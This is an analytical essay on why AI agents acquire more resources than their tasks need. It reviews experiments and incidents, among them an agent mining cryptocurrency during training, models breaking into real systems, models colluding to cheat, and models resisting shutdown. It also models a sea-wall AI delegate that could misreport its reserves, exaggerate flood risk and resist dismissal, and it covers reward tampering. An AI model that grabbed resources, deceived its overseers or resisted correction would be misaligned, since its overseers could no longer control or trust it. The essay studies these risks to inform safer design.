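An agent might take more than its task needs for at least three reasons. It may be failing, and extra resources would give it a real chance of success. For example, it may take a second machine because the first can't do the job, as a person would. It may have almost certainly succeeded and be trying to remove the last doubt. Or the extra resources may do nothing for the task, and it may be repeating a habit it learned in training. The reply from certainty predicts only the attempt to remove the last doubt.

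### Holding a level steady

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a simple test of a satiable goal, in which two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each control a simulated body. At each step, the model reads how far an internal level is from its target and replies with the number of potatoes to eat. Random changes also push the level up or down. Potatoes are unlimited, but overeating lowers the model's reward just as undereating does. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps.

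Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage. When they had two independent levels, they often kept both near their targets for a while and then began to consume far too much for one of them. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above target on one level at step 28. From step 31 it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time and was 10,984 above target. In the steps the paper prints from this trial, the other level stayed within 10 units of its target.

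Pihlakas and Kuriakose call such failures frequent but give no overall rate, because they wanted to illustrate the patterns. Ten trials per model would give only a rough estimate, since five failures in ten could reflect a true rate from about 20% to 80%. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averaging the trials would hide the failures, because they start at different steps and can affect either objective.

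The reply from certainty doesn't explain this behaviour. The model had access to its level at every step, each extra unit lowered its reward, and it could not save the surplus for another purpose. It was therefore failing to pursue its bounded goal, not pursuing it too thoroughly.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that confused models fall back on unbounded maximisation, which reinforcement learning treats as the normal case. But in the GPT-4o mini trial, the amount went up by five each time, whereas an agent maximising its consumption from an unlimited supply could have asked for a million units at once. The steady increase looks more like a model continuing a number sequence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this "self-imitation drift", in which a model predicts its next action from its recent ones instead of from its instructions. They also suggest that models have trouble keeping track of two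 objectives, or that repetitive work shifts their internal state in a way resembling boredom.

The models' context, the text they can take in at once, was far from full. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which models' breakdowns had no clear connection to when their context filled up. But a long history can mislead a model well before it fills the context, especially if much of it is the model's own mistakes. Researchers could check this by showing the model only its instructions and current levels at each step. If the overeating stopped, the history was probably causing it.

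BioBlue also includes a task with two unbounded objectives, where each extra unit is worth less than the last and the model can collect ten units per step in total, so the best plan is to balance the two. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one objective from step 11 and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balancing works better helped considerably, though they still sometimes failed. Since similar failures occur with bounded and unbounded objectives, the bound itself may not cause the difficulty. Both models date from 2024, so these results may not apply to the far more capable agents of 2026.

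### Shortcuts at work

Newer experiments test whether agents break rules when doing so would help them finish a job. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven jobs, each with an approved route and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. The agent can scale the service back and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

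The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate also depended on the conditions, which had 210 runs each.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route works | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
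| Rule about the shortcut left vague, approved route works | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful, approved route works | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless, approved route works | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect. An agent that follows the rules then cannot finish the job, so its chance of success is very low unless it takes the shortcut. In one such run, GLM-5.1 cut costs as far as it safely could and then took the 500 credits it still lacked from another team. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the logs of all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent had clearly taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the approved route first.

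If these agents had been trying to remove their last doubts, they should have been tempted by the forbidden shortcut even when the approved route worked. But they took it in only 1.9% of baseline runs, and they finished 98.9% of jobs when the approved route was open. A small doubt should also have given them more reason to break the rule when success mattered more, but describing the task as critical made no difference. This is modest evidence that the reply from certainty doesn't describe these models. However, the experiment had only four cases in each condition, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and the shortcuts were ways to finish a job rather than extra checks on a finished one.

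Habit alone doesn't explain the results either, because an agent acting purely from habit would take the shortcut whether or not it helped. When the shortcut was allowed, agents took it 17 times if it was useful and once if it was not.

In a follow-up on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but the results suggest that developers can reduce this kind of acquisition by giving an agent an acceptable way to fail.

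Chess agents show a similar pattern. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with early studies of ape language, describes agents that sometimes altered the board in their own favour when playing a very strong program, especially when the researchers had told them that normal play could not win. The same paper describes models that overwrote a shutdown command partway through a set of maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions, though it looks like an agent protecting its task.

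In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for agents that took more access or resources than a job required. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer, doing ten jobs in a row with up to 25 turns for each. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 jobs, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases, or 1.4% of all jobs. The judge flagged resource acquisition in particular at an average rate of 0.87%.

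Power-seeking was more common on harder jobs. The judge flagged it in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer jobs give an agent more chances to do something wrong, which probably explains part of the difference. If the short jobs averaged four turns and the long ones eighteen, the rate per turn only about doubled. The link with difficulty was clear in only some of the models. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often began the next job in the queue without being asked. Azarm and colleagues think hallucination explains much of what the judge flagged for that model.

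In some runs, the instructions warned that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was at 69%, went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier, and openly said why. It was trying to raise a score that was too low. Azarm and colleagues describe repairs only when the score was below the threshold, whereas an agent seeking certainty would have kept making them well above 70%.

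### Computing power and access that nobody granted

Agents have also taken resources when no experiment was designed to tempt them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source coding agent, on Alibaba Cloud's servers. ROME was given limited tasks, such as fixing software so that it passed a set of tests, and was supposed to work inside a closed environment. When the firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred and coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

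The report calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by reinforcement learning, but the evidence does not show that they were instrumental. Mining produces money, but the team identifies nothing the agent would have used the money for, and money would not have helped the software pass its tests. So, at least for the assigned tasks, the agent was not mining to raise a low chance of success or to remove a last doubt about succeeding. The best remaining explanation is a learned habit, but this is puzzling because rewarding an agent for passing tests should not in itself teach it to mine cryptocurrency. The model may have picked up the idea from text about mining and tried it. Comparing how often it attempted to mine before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether the training taught it to do so.

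In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the review found that three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring it applies to released models.

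These agents gained access that nobody had granted, but a cybersecurity test may ask a model to break into a computer. A model that mistook a real system for part of the test would have been doing its assigned task on the wrong target. We also can't infer from three incidents in 141,000 runs how often models would do this given the chance, because only runs with a way onto the internet could have produced an incident.

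The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models also cheated. Given questions that tested their cybersecurity skills, they instead worked together on ways to cheat and traded ideas on a secret message board. Staff didn't notice for weeks. The models may have cheated because the questions were too hard for them, or out of habit if training had rewarded cheating. Their cheating would support the reply from certainty only if they already had answers they thought were right and cheated to make sure. Knowing whether they cheated as often on easy questions would help test this. Outside the companies' own tests, a British safety evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions online, Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

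### An experiment that would separate the two causes

None of BioBlue, *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* varies an agent's horizon while keeping its goal the same. BioBlue comes closer to varying the goal while keeping the horizon the same, because its bounded and unbounded tasks both last 100 steps, but the tasks also differ in that only the unbounded objectives compete for a limited total. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last for days or weeks, since their own may have been too short for instrumental behaviour to emerge. But longer tests alone would not isolate the effect of the horizon, because they would also give agents more chances to misbehave and a longer history to imitate.

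A better experiment would vary the length of the scoring period and record a decision that every agent makes at the start. Suppose an agent runs a simulated workshop with one machine, which makes one part per round. In each round, the workshop has a 1% chance of closing for good. Each extra machine divides that risk by ten and makes another part per round. Before the first round, the agent can spend points on up to 20 extra machines. Some agents score 100 points if the workshop is still open at the end, while others score one point for every part. The scoring period is either 10 or 100 rounds. An agent that maximises its expected score would buy the following numbers of machines.

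| Goal | Rounds that count | Machines bought at 5 points each | Machines bought at 20 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the workshop open | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the workshop open | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Make as many parts as possible | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Make as many parts as possible | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Over ten rounds, the first extra machine raises the workshop's chance of staying open from 90.4% to 99.0%, which is worth 8.6 points to an agent with the bounded goal. The second adds only 0.9 points. An agent that wants parts gains about ten points from every machine, so it buys every machine offered at 5 points and none at 20. Results from real agents would support the horizon explanation if the agents bought more machines over 100 rounds than over ten, whatever their goal, and the unbounded-goal explanation if their purchases depended on the goal and not on the number of rounds.

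A second version could test the reply from certainty by starting with a workshop that already has a 99.9% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Another machine is then worth less than a tenth of a point to an agent with the bounded goal. The reply from certainty predicts that this agent will take free machines but refuse to give up a point for each one. An agent that trades points for machines only when the workshop is unreliable is raising a low chance of success. Researchers could also check whether the agent acquires machines out of habit by offering some that do nothing and making this clear in the instructions.

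A language model might not be trying to earn points, though, and might instead do what it predicts the researchers want. Training separate copies of a model on each of the four scoring rules would be a stronger test, because each copy would have learned its goal and horizon rather than read them in its instructions. Researchers could then give the copies an unrelated task and see whether the ones trained on 100 rounds still acquired more resources.

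## Whether a patient delegate with modest goals is coherent

The conflict between principal and delegate is easier to measure in a public version of the painting caretaker's job. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of the sea walls around a low-lying city. The government discounts the future at 5% a year, which gives a result fifty years away a weight of about 0.09. The AI discounts it at 0.5% a year, which gives the same result a weight of about 0.78, and its only goal is to keep the walls at a fixed standard. Like the caretaker the painting's owner wanted, the AI is a patient but modest delegate, meaning that it weighs the future more heavily than its principal does but has a bounded goal.

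### A capped goal over a long future

Let s<sub>t</sub> be the strength of the walls in year t, measured so that the required standard is 1. The delegate's utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \min(s_t,\, 1), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.005}.$$

A year counts for 1 whether the walls just meet the standard or are twice as strong as required. A year at 60% of the standard counts for 0.6. Even if the walls meet the standard forever, the total is only 201, compared with 21 for an agent with the same goal and the government's discount rate.

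Patience and modesty are consistent because patience depends on γ and modesty on the cap, and a designer can change either without changing the other. The formula also gives every possible future a number, and an agent that maximises the expected value of such a number satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so it would never drive in circles like Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among cities formed a loop. Because its discount rate is constant, it also doesn't abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

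The cap limits how good any one year can be, but not how many good years the delegate wants. The delegate would refuse to trade sound walls for a 50% chance of walls three times as strong. Yet it would risk the city's whole future on a gamble that slightly raised the expected number of sound years, because, apart from discounting, each additional sound year counts as much as the one before. To prevent such gambles, a designer would also have to make the delegate risk-averse about the total across years.

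### Why an impatient government might appoint one

A government with a constant discount rate of 5% would seem to do best with a delegate that also discounts at 5%. Suppose a stronger foundation costs £10 million now and prevents £50 million of damage in fifty years. Preventing that damage is worth £4.4 million today to the government, but £39 million to a more patient delegate that discounts at 0.5%. The patient delegate would build the stronger foundation, which the government considers a waste of money.

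Appointing the delegate can still make sense if its patience changes what other people do now. Developers may pay more for public land behind walls that they expect to last, and the government can weigh that money against the cost of foundations it would not have chosen. The cap also helps because it limits the bill, whereas a patient delegate that always wanted stronger walls would have no such limit. If keeping the standard takes £13 million a year, the commitment costs the government about £273 million in today's terms, which it can compare with the benefits.

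A government may also distrust its successors. Suppose each year's government gives full weight to the current year and half weight to everything later. Maintenance costs £10 million and prevents £15 million of damage the year after. Today's government values that benefit at £7.5 million, so it puts the work off. But it wants next year's government to do the work, because it values next year's maintenance at a cost of £5 million and a benefit of £7.5 million. Next year's government then puts the work off for the same reason. Each government would gain from a delegate that its successors could not easily overrule. A government that discounts at a constant 5% a year would not disagree with its successors in this way, so this argument applies only when impatience is concentrated on the present.

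The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a similar case for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Surprise inflation briefly raises output, so governments are tempted to create it. Workers and firms expect this and build it into wages, and the country ends up with inflation and no lasting gain in output. Rogoff showed that a government does better to appoint a "conservative" banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. In a standard version of the model, the government wants to minimise

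$$\lambda (y-k)^2 + \pi^2,$$

where y is output relative to its normal level, k is the higher level the government would like, π is inflation and λ is the weight on output. Suppose λ and k are both 1, and random shocks to output have a standard deviation of 2. The government's average loss is 4 if the banker shares its weight on output, about 3.5 if the banker's weight is half as large, and 5 if the banker cares only about inflation. A delegate who disagrees with the government can thus serve it better by its own standards, but one who disagrees too much serves it worse.

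Rogoff's banker dislikes inflation more than the government does but is equally patient. The comparison is still useful because the arrangement works only if the government can't overrule the banker once wages are fixed, which is when it will most want to. The developers who buy land behind the sea walls need a similar assurance that the delegate can't be overruled.

### The government as a danger to the walls

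The delegate will want that assurance too, for reasons that come from its own goal:

1. It wants the walls to meet the standard every year, including distant years.
2. Some years will bring severe storms, so it wants a reserve.
3. The government gives distant years little weight, so it would rather spend part of the reserve now.
4. The government can take the reserve or end the delegate's mandate.
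5. So the government is itself a hazard to the goal, and the delegate has reason to guard against it.

Suppose upkeep costs £10 million in a normal year, but storms raise that to £30 million in one year out of ten. The government provides £13 million a year. The delegate falls £17 million short in a bad year, so a reserve of £51 million would cover three bad years in a row. The chance that any given four years are all bad is one in 10,000, so further savings would add little. The delegate therefore wants only a limited amount of money to deal with storms.

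Suppose also that the delegate won't need the last £10 million for thirty years, and that it earns 3% a year above inflation until then. It will grow to about £24 million, which is worth £21 million to the delegate today but only £5.6 million to the government, so the government would rather have the £10 million now. If the government has a 5% chance each year of taking the reserve, and a storm too large for the reserve has a 1% chance each year, the government is the greater threat to the delegate. Within thirty years, there is a 79% chance that the government takes the reserve and a 26% chance of such a storm.

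Losing its mandate might be worse. If the walls then decayed permanently to 60% of the standard, the delegate would lose 0.4 in every later year, or 80 in total after discounting. It would let the walls fall 80% below the standard this year if that cut the chance of dismissal by one percentage point. A delegate with the same goal and a 5% discount rate would lose only 8 in total, and would accept a fall of only 8% for the same reduction in risk.

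*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, draws the same lesson from Thornley's theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Patience helps make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Thornley leaves open whether people could ensure that manipulating the button would always require such an agent to give up more than it was willing to.

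The delegate could protect itself by understating its reserve or exaggerating the flood risk before each budget. It could also pour concrete earlier than the engineering requires, since the government can't take concrete back. It would do these things without wanting walls stronger than the standard, so the limit on how strong it wants the walls to be doesn't limit how much influence over the budget it would find useful.

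However, the delegate would not mind being replaced by an equally good successor, because its utility depends on the walls and not on who looks after them. If the government prepares a competent handover, the delegate has much less reason to resist dismissal. Legal rules about when anyone may draw on the reserve would give it less reason to hide money, but would make it harder for the government to use the money in a real emergency.

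Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's argument ignores how a request to stop affects the agent. The request is evidence that continuing might do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also be reluctant to disobey. For the flood-defence delegate, an order to stop building might indicate that engineers have found a fault. But an order to hand over the reserve before an election is not evidence about floods, and the delegate's utility function depends only on the walls. The effect Thorstad describes would protect the government only if the designer also made the delegate care about following instructions.

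The bound on the delegate's utility makes it easier to give that concern enough weight. Nothing it could do for the walls is worth more than 201, so a penalty of 202 for disobedience would outweigh any possible gain. No finite penalty would be enough for an agent with unbounded utility. But disobedience is hard to define. If the delegate thinks an action has only a 1% chance of counting as disobedience, the expected penalty is about 2, while keeping its mandate may be worth 80. Thorstad notes that Thornley doubts whether developers could reliably train an aversion to button manipulation, but replies that agents with ordinary respect for people's wishes would not need special training.

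Experiments with earlier language models partly support that reply. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when told either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Clear requests evidently matter a great deal, but these models had only a few maths problems to lose, whereas the delegate would be giving up decades of sound walls.

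### Whether modesty lasts

A capable delegate might one day be able to rewrite itself or build its own successor. Its goals would then stay modest only if it had no good reason to change them.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that an agent content with a threshold does have such a reason. If U is what the agent values, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}].$$

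A satisficer can therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, and this may be the easiest way. A reader gave an example where it is the only way. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and get ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take ten, which raises the expected total to nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

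This shows that a satisficer sometimes has reason to change, which is a weaker claim than the title of Armstrong's post. A satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold doesn't need to rewrite itself. Sally could also avoid rewriting herself if she could choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Armstrong took that as evidence that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser anyway, but another reader pointed out that the two could still differ whenever several plans met the threshold.

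The flood-defence delegate caps the value of each outcome before it takes the average, so it isn't a satisficer of this kind. A plan with a 1% chance of walls 100 times as strong as required and a 99% chance of no walls has an average strength equal to the requirement, so it would satisfy an agent that only needed the average to meet the standard. The delegate counts the giant walls as 1, like any sound walls, so it values the plan at 0.01. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong agrees that agents with bounded utility functions are already maximisers. They therefore have nothing to convert to, although they still face the reply from certainty.

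The delegate has a reason to keep its cap. An uncapped successor might give up sound walls for a 2% chance of walls 100 times as strong, a trade the delegate would consider a disaster. But if an uncapped successor could meet the standard just as reliably, the delegate would not object, whatever else it did to the surrounding country.

Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with laziness, a dislike of doing more than necessary. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium", since a lazy AI would not object to curing its laziness if that took little effort. The flood-defence delegate isn't lazy in this sense, because it will work as hard as the standard requires and has no dislike of work to overcome.

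Yudkowsky and Soares have a broader doubt about training that does apply to the delegate. Developers could build practice problems that penalise an AI for doing too much, but they predict that this would produce only a "surface patch" that fails as the AI becomes more capable. They think planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They base this prediction on their reading of past research, not on an experiment. It is also less convincing for a capped goal than for laziness, because an agent that maximises expected sound years still pushes in one direction. It remains an open question whether training could instil the cap and keep it in place as the agent grew more capable.

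In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill defend a third kind of modesty, constant absolute risk aversion, given by the utility function 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>, where w is wealth. They argue that an AI with this utility function satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody could exploit its preferences with a series of trades. This is their reply to the objection that an AI might reconsider preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

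They also consider the argument that a cautious agent should accept good gambles if it will face many of them. Take a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Over 100 tosses, the average profit is $5,000 and the chance of losing money is less than one in 2,000, so many people who would refuse one toss would accept 100. An agent with α at 0.01 would not. It accepts a gamble X only if the average of e<sup>−0.01X</sup> is below 1. For one toss, the average is about 1.43, and for n independent tosses it is

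$$\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{-0.01X}]\big)^n \approx 1.43^n,$$

which moves further above 1 with every toss. For the same reason, a thousand copies of the AI would not agree to start gambling together.

This is a good answer to the worry that reasoning alone would remove the agent's caution. It doesn't show that the AI would keep a preference it had come to find silly, since people sometimes drop consistent preferences. It also doesn't show that training would produce the preference, and Forethought accepts that real AIs could only approximate it. The point about consistency applies equally to the flood-defence delegate.

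Modesty is less secure when it comes from a rule outside the utility function. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose penalising an AI for changing the world, but the AI has to calculate the penalty using its own probability estimates. They concede that an agent whose goal isn't a utility function will try to change that goal if it can, and that careless programming might let the AI alter those estimates.

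| Kind of modesty | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Accepting any plan above a threshold of expected utility | Becoming a maximiser may be an acceptable plan, and sometimes the only one |
| Disliking effort | Building a harder-working successor may save effort |
| A cap on how much each outcome counts | The agent has no reason to remove it, but training may fail to instil it |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | The same |
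| A penalty that depends on the agent's own estimates | The agent may change how it makes the estimates |

### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

Designers don't have to put patience and modesty in the same agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, divide them between an agent and its overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its present reward plus its discounted later rewards. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, an agent that takes action a in state s learns to maximise only

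$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent's discount factor is 0, so any foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not its later ones. A flood-defence delegate trained this way would gain nothing by hiding money now to improve its scores in later years.

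The MONA paper tests its training method in three settings where an agent could cheat by using earlier steps to make later rewards easier to earn. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a "bad programmer" so that training could improve it, which may have affected the strategies it tried.

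In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

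In the third setting, a simple grid world, the researchers varied the agent's horizon. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, they could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can produce a harmful plan while the task stays the same, although the plan was to tamper with a sensor, not to gather resources.

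The overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible without waiting to see its results. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the cheating came back. But judging without seeing results means the agent can't easily learn plans whose benefits the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An overseer would probably also reject a sea wall of unfamiliar design, even if it would prove its worth after eighty years.

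An impatient government faces a more basic difficulty, because if its own ministers give the approval, the delegate will in effect discount at 5%. To get a more patient delegate, the government would need more patient overseers, such as a board of engineers, but it would then have the same reasons for overruling the board as it had for overruling the delegate. The delegate also still has an incentive to win approval by misleading whoever gives it.

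### An agent that cares only about the current session

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that cares only about its reward within one episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It can plan many steps ahead within the episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets nothing for the remaining steps. By the time it could use power in the outside world, it would already have all the reward it cares about, so that power is of no use to it.

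The agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter that number later. To discourage this suspicion, the design penalises models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that modelling the relevant parts of the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They prove that, under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The algorithm would need an impossible amount of computing power, so the result shows only what a design could achieve in principle.

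Even this agent has some reason to regard its principal, the operator, as a hazard. If the operator leaves early, the agent loses its remaining rewards, so it would benefit from keeping the operator in the room. The time limit on each episode restricts how much it could gain by doing so.

The design leaves the agent with no concern for anything after the door opens. The agent could propose a fifty-year plan for the sea walls, but it would care whether the plan convinced the operator, not whether the walls held. Its designers suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal, which would help operators become better judges. The operators would still have to provide the concern for the long term, as the overseer does in MONA.

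### Penalties for changing the world

A low-impact agent can have a long horizon, because the limit applies to how much it changes. Armstrong and Levinstein give it the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise, the agent might accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. R has no ceiling.

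To measure impact, the agent compares the world it expects with the world it would expect if a fault had stopped anyone from switching it on. One version tracks perhaps billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent that took over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. But the right value of μ is hard to find. If a designer gradually lowered it from a very high level, the agent might do nothing for a million steps and then do something dangerous on the next, with no safe setting in between.

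This method penalises a delegate according to how much the world differs from one in which nobody switched it on. If a delegate maintains a city's flood defences for fifty years, people will have built homes and had children in a part of the city that might otherwise be under water. This difference grows the longer the delegate succeeds, so the penalty discourages the results a patient delegate is meant to produce.

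Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting a particular success from the penalty by comparing the world in which the agent succeeds with one in which the same success happens without it. They want that success to be reasonably likely without the agent, so that the comparison world isn't too strange. Suppose the walls would meet the standard in 90% of years without the delegate. The chance of fifty successful years in a row is then about 0.5%, and the chance of 200 is less than one in a billion. Exempting each year separately would keep the chance at 90%, but designers would still have to decide how to treat effects that build up from one year to the next.

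### Budgets, mandates and yearly targets

Governments already limit human agencies more simply, for example by giving them a fixed sum each year and taking back what they don't spend. Doing the same with the flood-defence delegate would leave no reserve for anyone to raid. But £13 million wouldn't cover the roughly one year in ten that costs £30 million, so the delegate would miss the standard in those years. Giving it £30 million every year would fix that, but £20 million would lie idle in most years. Insurance would be less wasteful. At a fair price, £2 million a year would buy a £20 million payout in each bad year, and the insurer would hold the money instead of the delegate. The government could still cancel the policy, but there would be no large fund for it to spend.

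An agent with a yearly target may care about meeting it every year or only this year. The delegate already has a yearly target, since it can score no more than 1 in any year, but it cares about all future years and so wants a reserve. An agent that cared only about this year's target would have no reason to protect its position next year or to paint steel that won't rust until the year after.

A mandate that expires after ten years has the same problem over a longer period. Suppose the delegate can repair a wall for £1 million with steel that lasts ten years or for £2 million with concrete that lasts fifty. If its utility function includes only the years of its mandate, it will choose steel. Over fifty years, five such delegates would spend £5 million when £2 million would have been enough.

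Agents near the end of a mandate may also take risks that could harm their principal. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* gives the example of an AI assistant that loses its user if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer raises satisfaction by 7 points on average. A very detailed one raises it by only 4.5, because it has a 5% chance of lowering it by 100. If the user has 10 points left and one round remains, the assistant can't lose more than those 10. For the assistant, the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the very detailed one, so it gives the very detailed answer. A flood-defence delegate with little money and one year left might skip inspections for the same reason, and the residents would bear the loss.

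The government could correct for this by scoring the condition of the walls at the end of the mandate:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \min(s_t,\, 1) + \gamma^T V.$$

Here T is the length of the mandate and V is an independent engineer's valuation of the walls at the handover. If V takes account of how long the walls will last, the delegate chooses concrete. The delegate no longer needs to care about anything after year T, but the engineer does. The delegate also has a reason to influence the valuation, though the government knows when that will happen and can prepare for it.

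Thorstad describes a different approach, in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs, but has no preference about how long that is. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each. The same training would remove the flood-defence delegate's reason to fight dismissal without making it careless in office.

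Thorstad objects that an agent should often prefer the longer game. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an agent that picks each equally often collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. A flood-defence delegate trained to choose this way would be as likely to ignore the form that renews its mandate as to fill it in, so the government would have to remember to renew the mandate itself.
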